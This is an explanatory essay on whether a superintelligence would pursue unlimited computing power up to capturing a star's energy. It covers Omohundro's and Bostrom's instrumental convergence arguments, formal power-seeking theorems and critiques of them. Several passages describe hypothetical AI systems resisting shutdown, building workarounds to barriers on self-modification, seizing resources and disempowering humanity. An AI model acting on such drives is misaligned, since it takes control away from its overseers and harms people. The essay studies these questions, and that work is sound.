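# Would a superintelligence seek ever more computing power, up to the energy of a star?

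## What the projection claims, and the scales of energy involved

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers in computer science, philosophy and astronomy have asked for decades what such a system would do, and a common answer is that it would keep gathering computing power, and the energy to run it, with no obvious stopping point. On this view, today's data centres lead to industry that covers much of the planet, and then to a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate orbiting collectors that together capture much of a star's light. The forecast mixes sound physics with much speculation, so its parts are easier to judge separately.

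The projection uses a few terms that need defining. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a computer program. Saying that a program "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it reliably picks actions that lead to that thing, and implies nothing about feelings. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone saving for a house wants the money instrumentally, and would need less of it if the house were free. Compute, or computing power, means the number of operations a system can perform and the chips and electricity that supply them. Self-improvement means a system making its own software, hardware or successors more capable. A program that designs a faster chip for its next version is improving itself in this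 sense, even if it never changes its own code.

### Five claims

The projection consists of five claims:

1. A capable agent has reason to want more compute, whatever its final goal.
2. More compute makes such an agent more capable.
3. Industry can grow until its energy use reaches the scale of a planet.
4. Industry can then grow to the scale of a star.
5. Computing on the scale of a star is worth what it costs.

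A critic may reject any one of them while granting the other four. For instance, one critic could accept that engineers may one day surround the Sun with collectors but think that no sensible agent would bother, because better chips would deliver enough computing for less. Another could think that a machine would seek the Sun's whole output but never get it.

The claim about wanting compute concerns motives. The others concern economics and physics, including how much ability extra computing adds, how far factories and power stations can multiply, and what the project would cost and return. The claim about worth also partly concerns motives, since a thing is worth its cost only to somebody with a use for it. The claims about industrial growth can hold even if the claim about motives fails, because human companies and governments also want energy, and competition among them might increase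 energy use in the same way without an ambitious machine in charge. The claims about physics also don't establish a motive, since proof that a Dyson swarm is physically possible would not give anyone a reason to build one.

The full projection requires all five claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them alone. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the full projection has only about a 33% chance. The 80% figure is illustrative, but it shows why five plausible claims don't by themselves justify a confident conclusion.

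### The ladder of power

Computers run on energy, so energy is a common measure for every stage of the projection. Energy is measured in joules or watt-hours, and power, the rate at which something uses energy, is measured in watts. A 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour of energy in an hour.

Data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models, use the least energy of the cases considered here. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Averaged over the year, that is about 55 gigawatts, or 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts. By the IEA's figures, it was about 1.5% of the world's electricity demand. Only part of it went to AI, but consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%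 that year, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost double the 2025 figure.

All human energy use, which includes the fuel for cars, furnaces and power stations, runs at roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2016), in a review of the ways to classify civilisations by energy, gave 1.77 × 10¹³ watts for 2012, and consumption has grown since. Shared among some eight billion people, the present figure is about 2,500 watts each, or twenty-five times the heat that a resting human body gives off. The electricity that data centres use is about one part in 360 of the total. (The comparison is rough, because power stations burn more energy as fuel than they deliver as electricity.)

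About 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere, by Ćirković's figure, nearly nine thousand times the power people use. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, and the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of that.

| | Power (watts) | Multiple of all human energy use | Doublings from human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 average | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1/360 | – |
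| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 | about 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | about 44 |

Ratios this large are easier to picture as doublings, and the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal the sunlight that reaches the Earth (log₂(8,700) ≈ 13.1) and about 44 times to equal the Sun's total output (log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44.1). World energy use in 1800 is estimated at a little over 6 × 10¹¹ watts, so it has doubled about five times since then. The last 31 of the 44 doublings would take energy use beyond the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and they would have to happen in space because the heat from using that much energy here would bake the planet's surface.

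How long 44 doublings of energy use would take depends on the growth rate. At 1% a year, each doubling takes about 70 years, and all 44 take about 3,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, they would take 44 years. Much of the disagreement over the projection is about which of these rates is the better guide.

Watts are also an imperfect measure of compute, so the ladder shows only indirectly how much computing the projected energy would support. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, so a fixed supply of electricity supports more computing over time. Electricity demand has still risen, partly because newer uses, such as video generation and agents that work through long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than a short text answer.

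### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they use, as a practical aid to searching for them with radio telescopes. In the definitions that Ćirković quotes, a Type I civilisation uses 4 × 10¹² watts, close to the Earth's level at the time. Type II harnesses the energy of its own star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

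The gaps between the types are so wide that nearly everything of interest falls into them. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan therefore suggested decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ watts, and so on. Later writers turned his steps into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power in watts and K is the type. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so log₁₀ P is 13.3 and K = (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73. The Sun's output gives K = 2.06. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.73 is further from 1 than it looks. Each tenth of a point is a tenfold increase in power, and Type 1.0 requires 500 times what humanity uses now, or about nine more doublings.

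The meaning of "Type I" has also changed. Humanity had roughly reached it in 1964 by Kardashev's definition but is still far short of it by Sagan's. Other writers use the label for a civilisation with as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, which for the Earth is 1.12 on Sagan's scale. Ćirković warns against taking the energy values literally. Most stars in the Milky Way are fainter than the Sun, and a civilisation around one of them could use all of its star's light and still fall short of Kardashev's figure for Type II.

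### What Dyson proposed

Kardashev gave the "Dyson sphere" as his example of a Type II achievement, and he was apparently the first to use that name in the literature, according to a review by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020). The physicist Freeman Dyson had published the idea four years earlier in a short report, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), though he credited it to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. Dyson argued from the growth of population and industry that a technical species might come to occupy "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". The structure would hide the star from outside view and absorb its light. It would warm to between 200 and 300 kelvin and give off the same energy as infrared radiation at a wavelength of around 10 microns, which telescopes on the ground could look for.

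Dyson then checked that the quantities were not absurd. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Dyson argued only that others may have done this elsewhere, not that humans would. He was thinking of a place to live, and his report does not mention computers.

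Dyson's phrase "spherical shell revolving around the sun" caused trouble at once. Within a couple of weeks a science newsletter was calling it a "hollow ball", as the American computer scientist Robert Bradbury (2001) recalled in a mailing-list post, and several readers wrote to the journal *Science* to object. In a reply quoted by Wright, Dyson said that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star".

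Wright explains why a rigid shell would fail. A star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform spherical shell around it, wherever the star is inside the shell. The star pulls harder on each patch of the nearer side, but that side has less material, so the forces cancel exactly. Nothing therefore keeps the shell centred, and the slightest push would set it drifting towards a collision with the star unless engines kept correcting its position. Any departure from perfect symmetry would make the drift worse. Although the forces cancel over the shell as a whole, the star still pulls on each patch with full force, and the structure would buckle.

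A swarm avoids these problems because each collector orbits the star as a planet does and needs no support from its neighbours. Anders Sandberg (1997) pointed out in another mailing-list post that a swarm has no such gravitational stresses, though someone would have to manage the traffic. It also matters for the projection that a swarm is useful before it is complete. The light it captures grows in proportion to the number of collectors, so a builder can stop at any point or carry on. "Dyson sphere" remains the general name, and Wright applies it to any artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, whatever its shape.

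### How the two ideas met

The idea of machine superintelligence has a separate origin. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The passage is only about ability and does not mention energy or stars.

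The ideas of an intelligence explosion and of capturing a star's energy came together in the 1990s, largely on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists interested in very large engineering projects. Sandberg sent his post on swarms to this list, where members also often discussed "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a giant planet. In June 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) speculated there about how a Jupiter brain might escape the limits that black holes seemed to set on it. He later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's paragraph of 1965. This overlap of people helps explain why the two ideas so often appear together, but it is not evidence for either.

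Bradbury made the connection explicit a month after Yudkowsky's post. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) declared the Jupiter brain obsolete, arguing that a body of that size would melt if it used all of a star's power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. Bradbury proposed instead a computer for the "post-singularity age", the time after an explosion of the kind Good described. It would consist of layers of computing machinery around a star, so he called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. A longer manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), covered trends in computer hardware, solar power, Kardashev's levels and methods of construction. Bradbury's collectors would run a computer rather than keep a population alive, as Dyson's had been meant to do. According to Wright, Bradbury also argued that astronomers would have reason enough to search for a structure that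 only harvested energy and had nobody living in it.

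## The case that almost any goal rewards more computing power

The projection's first claim is that a capable agent has reason to want more compute, whatever its final goal. Most later writers have built on the version of this claim that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, his example is a robot that plays chess. Although its goal includes nothing about computers or electricity, Omohundro expects such a robot to copy itself onto other machines, take resources and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, unless its designers are very careful.

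He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A designer could perhaps build a chess robot without such a tendency, but would have to do something to keep it out.

The word "drive" is slightly misleading because it suggests an urge, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Most adults file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Getting more computers would likewise be only an instrumental goal for the chess robot.

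### Why a system would improve itself

Omohundro argues that a system able to look ahead has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm or a faster way of learning helps with everything it does afterwards, while most actions help with a goal only once. For example, a system that spends ten hours making itself 1% faster recovers that time after about 1,000 hours of work and gains from then on. A system whose task ends this afternoon lacks this reason, because it would never recover the ten hours.

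Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would remove this drive. Designers might deny a system access to its own code or make it averse to altering itself. But if an alteration would serve its goal, a capable system has reason to look for a way around the barrier, such as building a second program to do what it can't do itself.

Omohundro also expects a self-improving system to repair inconsistencies in its preferences, including ones that no rival has yet exploited. Imagine someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could travel round the loop for ever, spending time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. Economists have proved that an agent who avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes,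 weighted by their probabilities). Omohundro therefore expects a self-improving system to become more and more like a maximiser of expected utility.

A maximiser chooses the better plan even when a slightly worse one would be good enough. If one plan has a 99.9% chance of success and another has a 99.95% chance, and they are otherwise equal, it chooses the second. But the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes have high utility, so it takes a separate argument about resources to show that a maximiser would want more of anything in particular.

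Bostrom calls self-improvement of this kind "cognitive enhancement", and he makes more qualified claims about it than Omohundro does. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, so many agents have reason to want it. But an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and extra ability may not be worth the time, storage and processing it takes. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom is confident that cognitive enhancement would have very high value in one special case, when an agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. The projection to a Dyson swarm concerns something close to that case, so his qualifications weaken it less than they would a claim about AI systems in general.

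### Why it would gather resources

All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do work. The article *Instrumental convergence* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Omohundro's 2008 paper: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." With more processors, the chess robot could look more moves ahead, and it would need more electricity to run them. An agent can leave any surplus unused, so having more resources rarely makes it worse off.

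Bostrom generalised the observation into his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Orthogonality makes a machine's final goal hard to guess, but convergence means that some of its behaviour may be predictable anyway. Bostrom repeated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

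Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would still want more computing power than it needs to run its own mind. People often gather more than they need for status, but a superintelligence could have other reasons. It could use extra computers to think faster and for longer, or to run simulated worlds, and extra matter for backups and defences. Such projects could consume far more than one planet's resources.

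Acquiring more resources would also become easier as technology improved. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. In principle, one successful probe could lead to the settlement of much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify launching it. He argues that a machine concerned only with what happens on its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better uses for it.

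Discounting the future doesn't necessarily change the result. An impatient agent puts almost no present value on resources that a probe would gather 100 million years from now, but the same discount also shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch the probe. The launch is therefore about as worthwhile as it would be without the discount.

Bostrom applies the unlimited version of the argument only to what he calls a singleton, an agent so far ahead that it faces no serious opposition. An agent without efficient ways to reach resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find that they aren't worth pursuing. Rivals may already hold everything within reach. An agent that can't rule out the existence of other superintelligences also faces strategic considerations that, in his view, nobody fully understands yet.

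Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares give the current version of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book on superintelligence. Drivers have many destinations, they write, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any goals would likewise have reason to run on much more powerful computers, improve its own software and claim the stars as resources. They also think it might want to become larger or smarter as an end in itself, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

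Their imagined system has many strange preferences, possibly millions, whereas the chess robot has one simple goal. That strengthens the case, because a single open-ended preference gives the system a use for more resources even after it has satisfied all the others. If each of 500 preferences independently had a 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be 99.3%. These figures are only illustrative, and one system's preferences are unlikely to be independent. The open-ended preference would also have to matter enough to the system to justify the effort of pursuing it.

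In all these versions, showing that a strategy is better than doing nothing doesn't show that an agent would choose it, because another strategy may be better still. In Arbital's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket but could also buy one for $400. "Acquire resources" is so broad that the only alternative is to acquire none, which is unlikely to be the better plan. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much narrower, so it has many alternatives. Building a Dyson swarm is more like the pickaxe plan because it is one particular way of getting energy, and an agent with good reason to want energy might know of a better one.

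### When more is always better

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof more efficiently. It would still have a reason to want more computers after finding a proof, because it could always check the proof once more. Bostrom gives this reasoning for a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and which can always test again whether it has really made them.

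Suppose the machine values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and is 99.9% sure of its proof. Each further check halves the remaining doubt, because the machine can repair any error it finds. The first check raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.999 to 0.9995, which adds 0.0005 to the expected value. The next adds 0.00025, and the one after that 0.000125. The gain keeps halving but never reaches zero, so a machine that gives no weight to the resources it uses always does better by running another check and never stops.

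Now charge the machine 0.0001 for each check, in the same units as the value of the answer.

| Check | Doubt left afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | +0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | +0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

The fourth check costs more than it adds, so the machine stops after three, with a remaining doubt of one in 8,000. Check n is worth running only if its gain, 0.001/2ⁿ, is greater than its cost, c, so n must be less than log₂(0.001/c). Here the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. If each check were a thousand times cheaper, the limit would be about 13.3, and the machine would stop after 13. Because the gain halves with each check, a small fixed cost ends the process early. The process continues forever only if the cost is zero or keeps falling as fast as the gains do, which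 is why Bostrom's claim about ever-cheaper resources matters so much.

Electricity costs people money, but a machine that values only a correct answer loses nothing by using it. It would need some other reason to limit its computing. Its designers may have written a penalty into the goal, or it may have other goals that need the same computers. Taking more computers might also alarm people, who could switch the machine off before it delivers its answer. The machine in Minsky's story consumes the Earth because it has no such reason to stop.

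According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for each of its plans, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This is easy to believe of an agent that makes as many paperclips or diamonds as it can. It might even be true of an agent whose only goal is to keep a button pressed, because the energy of another star could power stronger defences and raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Arbital accepts that an agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects might take only the energy the task required. But designers would have to build in that restraint deliberately, and if they failed, the agent would by default use all the energy it could get.

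### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model, which makes its assumptions easier to examine. Their model universe is divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the strategy with the highest total value.

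The theorems concern a region the agent doesn't care about, meaning that it values every final state of the region equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in the region that may need some resources at the start but never reduces the stock, and at some point adds to it. Building solar panels is their example. They first prove that if the agent could carry out a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan includes harvesting the region.

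A second theorem gives a firmer result when the neglected region's resources are useful elsewhere. Say the agent can achieve a total of at most 10 in the other regions without those resources, and 12 with them. The agent values the neglected region equally whatever happens to it, so any plan that leaves it alone is worse than the plan that achieves 12. Every best plan therefore takes something from the neglected region.

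The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst possible states differ in value by only 1, the agent still harvests it, because the gain of 2 elsewhere is larger than any possible loss in the region. If they differed by 3, the theorem wouldn't determine whether the agent harvests the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the results with a universe made of bits, each of which starts as a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s in the first region to change the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns the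 second region instead, it has enough energy to change all four 0s into 1s.

Even if the agent cared about the second region, it would turn nearly all of that region's 0s into 1s or burn them, regardless of what anyone living there preferred. The model also allows for trade, but the agent trades with a region's occupants only as long as trade brings in more than taking their resources would.

The theorems aren't difficult, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the theorems are useful because they show what the argument requires. The agent must literally maximise a fixed set of values and know the consequences of its actions. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas any real machine is part of that world. Finally, the agent must gain more from extracting resources than it uses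 up in the process, and the theorems don't settle whether that would be true of the Earth.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

That model shows what an agent does when resources would help with its goal, but not how many goals this is true of. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied the related question of which actions are best for most goals.

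They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The process has a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

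Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads only to outcome A, while the right branch lets the agent choose between B, C and D. Whichever outcome it reaches, it stays there forever. A patient agent picks the branch that contains the outcome it values most. If the four values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent picks the right branch 75% of the time.

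Turner and colleagues don't need the values to be independent. They take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its values among the states, and count how many favor each choice. For example, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. Left is the best choice in the six where A gets the highest value, and right is best in the other 18. The general proof pairs each reward function for which left is best with one for which right is best, by swapping the values of A and B. Right is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as left, whatever the starting values.

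The main theorem applies this reasoning to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the long run matters to such an agent, so the relevant outcomes are states where it can remain and cycles it can repeat. Suppose one set of these outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither overlaps with any remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

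Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to shutdown. An agent that has shut down stays in a single state for ever, like outcome A, but a running agent can still reach many others. If it could reach 999 lasting outcomes by running, the count in the simple example would be 999 to 1 against shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, their more concrete example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score, because thousands of outcomes are still possible while the player is alive.

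Their measure of power is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a free choice between two lasting outcomes has 2/3. The power of a choice among n outcomes is n/(n + 1), so nine outcomes give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. More options always increase power, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. As with the repeated checks, even a small sacrifice to get the next option could outweigh its benefit.

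Despite the word "power", the result supports the projection only indirectly. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. They don't prove that these agents gather energy or computers, and only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. The theorem also applies to optimal policies, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. It gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, although designers are more likely to choose some goals than others. Philosophers have also challenged the wider thesis. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* argues that, for an agent with randomly selected desires, most of the goals on Bostrom's list have no better than even odds.

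### What sets compute apart

Both formal results assume an agent that already chooses the best plan. Thinking faster wouldn't help such an agent, so the results omit the main reason for wanting compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent computing only crudely, for example by letting the agent act once every hundred steps until it obtained a certain resource, and more often after that. They suggest that a reason to acquire computing power may apply only to bounded agents, which can't foresee everything and have to approximate. Every real machine is bounded, so the case for compute depends mostly on the informal argument.

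An agent with limited computing power could use more of it to compare more plans before acting, as a chess program does when given longer to think. It could also recheck its conclusions, like Minsky's machine, test changes to its own design, or train a successor. Compute is easier to switch between uses than other widely useful resources, such as steel and land. The same computer can plan in the morning and test a new design in the afternoon, whereas steel in a bridge is hard to turn into a ship. An agent therefore has reason to want compute even before it knows which of these tasks will matter most.

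Progress on one task also helps with the others. A better design reduces the resources needed for planning and checking, and better plans can bring in more computers, which then speed up the search for better designs. By contrast, having more steel doesn't by itself make its owner better at finding uses for it. How strong this feedback would be depends on how much ability extra compute provides, which can't be determined from the argument about motives.

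Compute is useful even for goals that seem to need few materials. A machine whose goal is to prove a theorem has no direct use for land or steel, but it can use processors. Processors need matter, electricity and space, so the machine has reason to acquire physical resources. In Minsky's story, a goal in pure mathematics leads to the loss of a planet for this reason.

The argument affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent connects compute with its own success. Arbital describes two ways this could happen. A system might understand that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. A system without that understanding might still learn the connection through training. If programmers gave it more computing power and its results improved, training might reinforce the behaviour that preceded the upgrade. Experiments are needed to determine whether existing systems do either.

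Even an agent that understands all this may have no use for more compute. Bostrom notes that knowledge that will never affect an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from a second processor, though more computing could still improve a program's play at chess, which is much harder. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with hard, open-ended problems, where further thought can keep improving their decisions, and weakest for agents with small tasks they can finish and easily verify.

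## The case that goals need not lead to unlimited acquisition

An agent might find resources useful without trying to get them, and might try to get them without wanting an unlimited amount. Most people could use a second house, but few set out to buy one, and hardly any of those buyers go on to buy every house on the street. The projection that a superintelligence would seek the energy of a star requires an agent that keeps acquiring more. A system that rented ten data centres and had no use for an eleventh would have sought compute, but it wouldn't go on to capture a star's energy.

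Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis relies on the inference that if something would help with many goals, many agents will pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might fail anyway. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know a plan's drawbacks and risks and what else the agent could do instead.

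Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost than we can. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on knowing what the agent wants, which we don't know according to the orthogonality thesis. His answer is only partial, because better engineering reduces the steel and labour that a solar farm requires, whatever the engineer wants, though how much an agent minds using them depends on its goals.

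In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many preferences probably has at least one that is open-ended. Thorstad's example shows that the system's other preferences may count against acting on the open-ended one.

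Thorstad argues that warnings about AI takeover depend on a very strong claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The projection that a superintelligence would seek a star's energy depends on a slightly different claim, because a system could take control of the Earth with far less energy and could in principle build a Dyson swarm with everyone's consent. A good argument against takeover is therefore not always a good argument against the swarm. But both claims are about how far agents would go, so evidence that agents want some resources establishes neither.

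### Desires picked at random

Gallow grants that a superintelligence might want anything, and asks what it would probably choose if its desires were selected at random. In his model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and each world gets a number for how much the agent desires it. Gallow's draft sets three conditions to keep the random selection neutral. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and learning some of the numbers reveals nothing about the rest. A choice counts as convergent if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of picking it from n options. This is a weak test, since an 11% chance is enough when there are ten options.

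Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. Suppose it can either calculate more digits of pi now or build a power station first. The power station would help with later calculations, but the agent might still prefer a history in which it never stopped calculating, because Gallow allows it to have preferences about how things came about as well as how they ended.

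With three or more options, some acts do become more likely than others. Gallow derives three biases.

The agent favours acts that leave less to chance. An act certain to lead to one world gets that world's number, which could be very high or very low. An act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds gets an average of their numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so a predictable act more often scores highest. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible scores is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. The square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely ones. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

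The agent also favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers it ten prizes, one a day, and it can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of turning down the first one.

Finally, the agent often favours keeping its present desires. Suppose that changing them would lead to one world, while keeping them would let it choose between two others. If the strengths of its desires for the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that keeping its desires gives it access to the world it most wants is two-thirds.

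Gallow finds support for only one of the five items on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals, and no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Enhancement may even be less likely than its alternatives, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will do once it is cleverer. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the preservation of goals, arguing in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

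A bias towards options that leave more choices for later isn't a bias towards survival either. In a draft paper, Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so if its desires are random and it settles on a whole plan at the start, it will probably play.

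One reader of the draft described a longer and more realistic decision, in which an agent could improve its technology or gather resources early and use them later. The reader expected most agents with random desires to do so. Gallow replied that opening up more plans makes an early step more likely to be chosen, but that the step becomes less likely to be chosen the harder its results are to predict. He didn't know which effect would be larger in this example. The reader then refined the objection, saying that Gallow compares one complete plan with another, while the convergence thesis is about how plans begin. Even if most of the best plans began with "improve technology", the reader argued, any two particular plans could be equally likely to be the better one.

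Another reader doubted that the numbers would be independent, since an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Suppose an agent can reach points 1, 2 and 3 on a line without a machine, or points 100, 200 and 300 with one. If the six values are independent, the machine gives no advantage. But if neighbouring points are worth almost the same, the three near points amount to one random draw, while the three distant points are still three. The best of these four draws is a distant point 75% of the time, so the agent will probably want the machine. Gallow's result is correct under his assumptions, but assuming independence makes resources look less useful than they probably are, because much of their value comes from reaching outcomes that differ greatly from one another.

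### What the theorems leave open

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the two formal results that writers most often cite in favour of instrumental convergence. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent strips resources from regions it doesn't care about, or cares about too little. Thorstad finds this plausible but hardly new, since people already treat things they care little about this way, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. The model gives no reason to expect an agent to give little weight to the region where people live. The agent's designers could set a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into that region from elsewhere.

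That is a reasonable answer to the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. It does much less to weaken the prediction of a Dyson swarm, because a benevolent goal can be just as open-ended as making paperclips. An agent that wanted as much as possible for humans would still have reason to collect energy from everywhere else.

The theorems also apply only where the agent can gain more resources than it uses to acquire them, which may not be possible if other agents defend those resources.

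Thorstad's main complaint about Turner and colleagues' result is that they only conjecture the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources. They would have to show that agents keep their options open by taking resources, and value open options so highly that they would take enough to disempower humanity.

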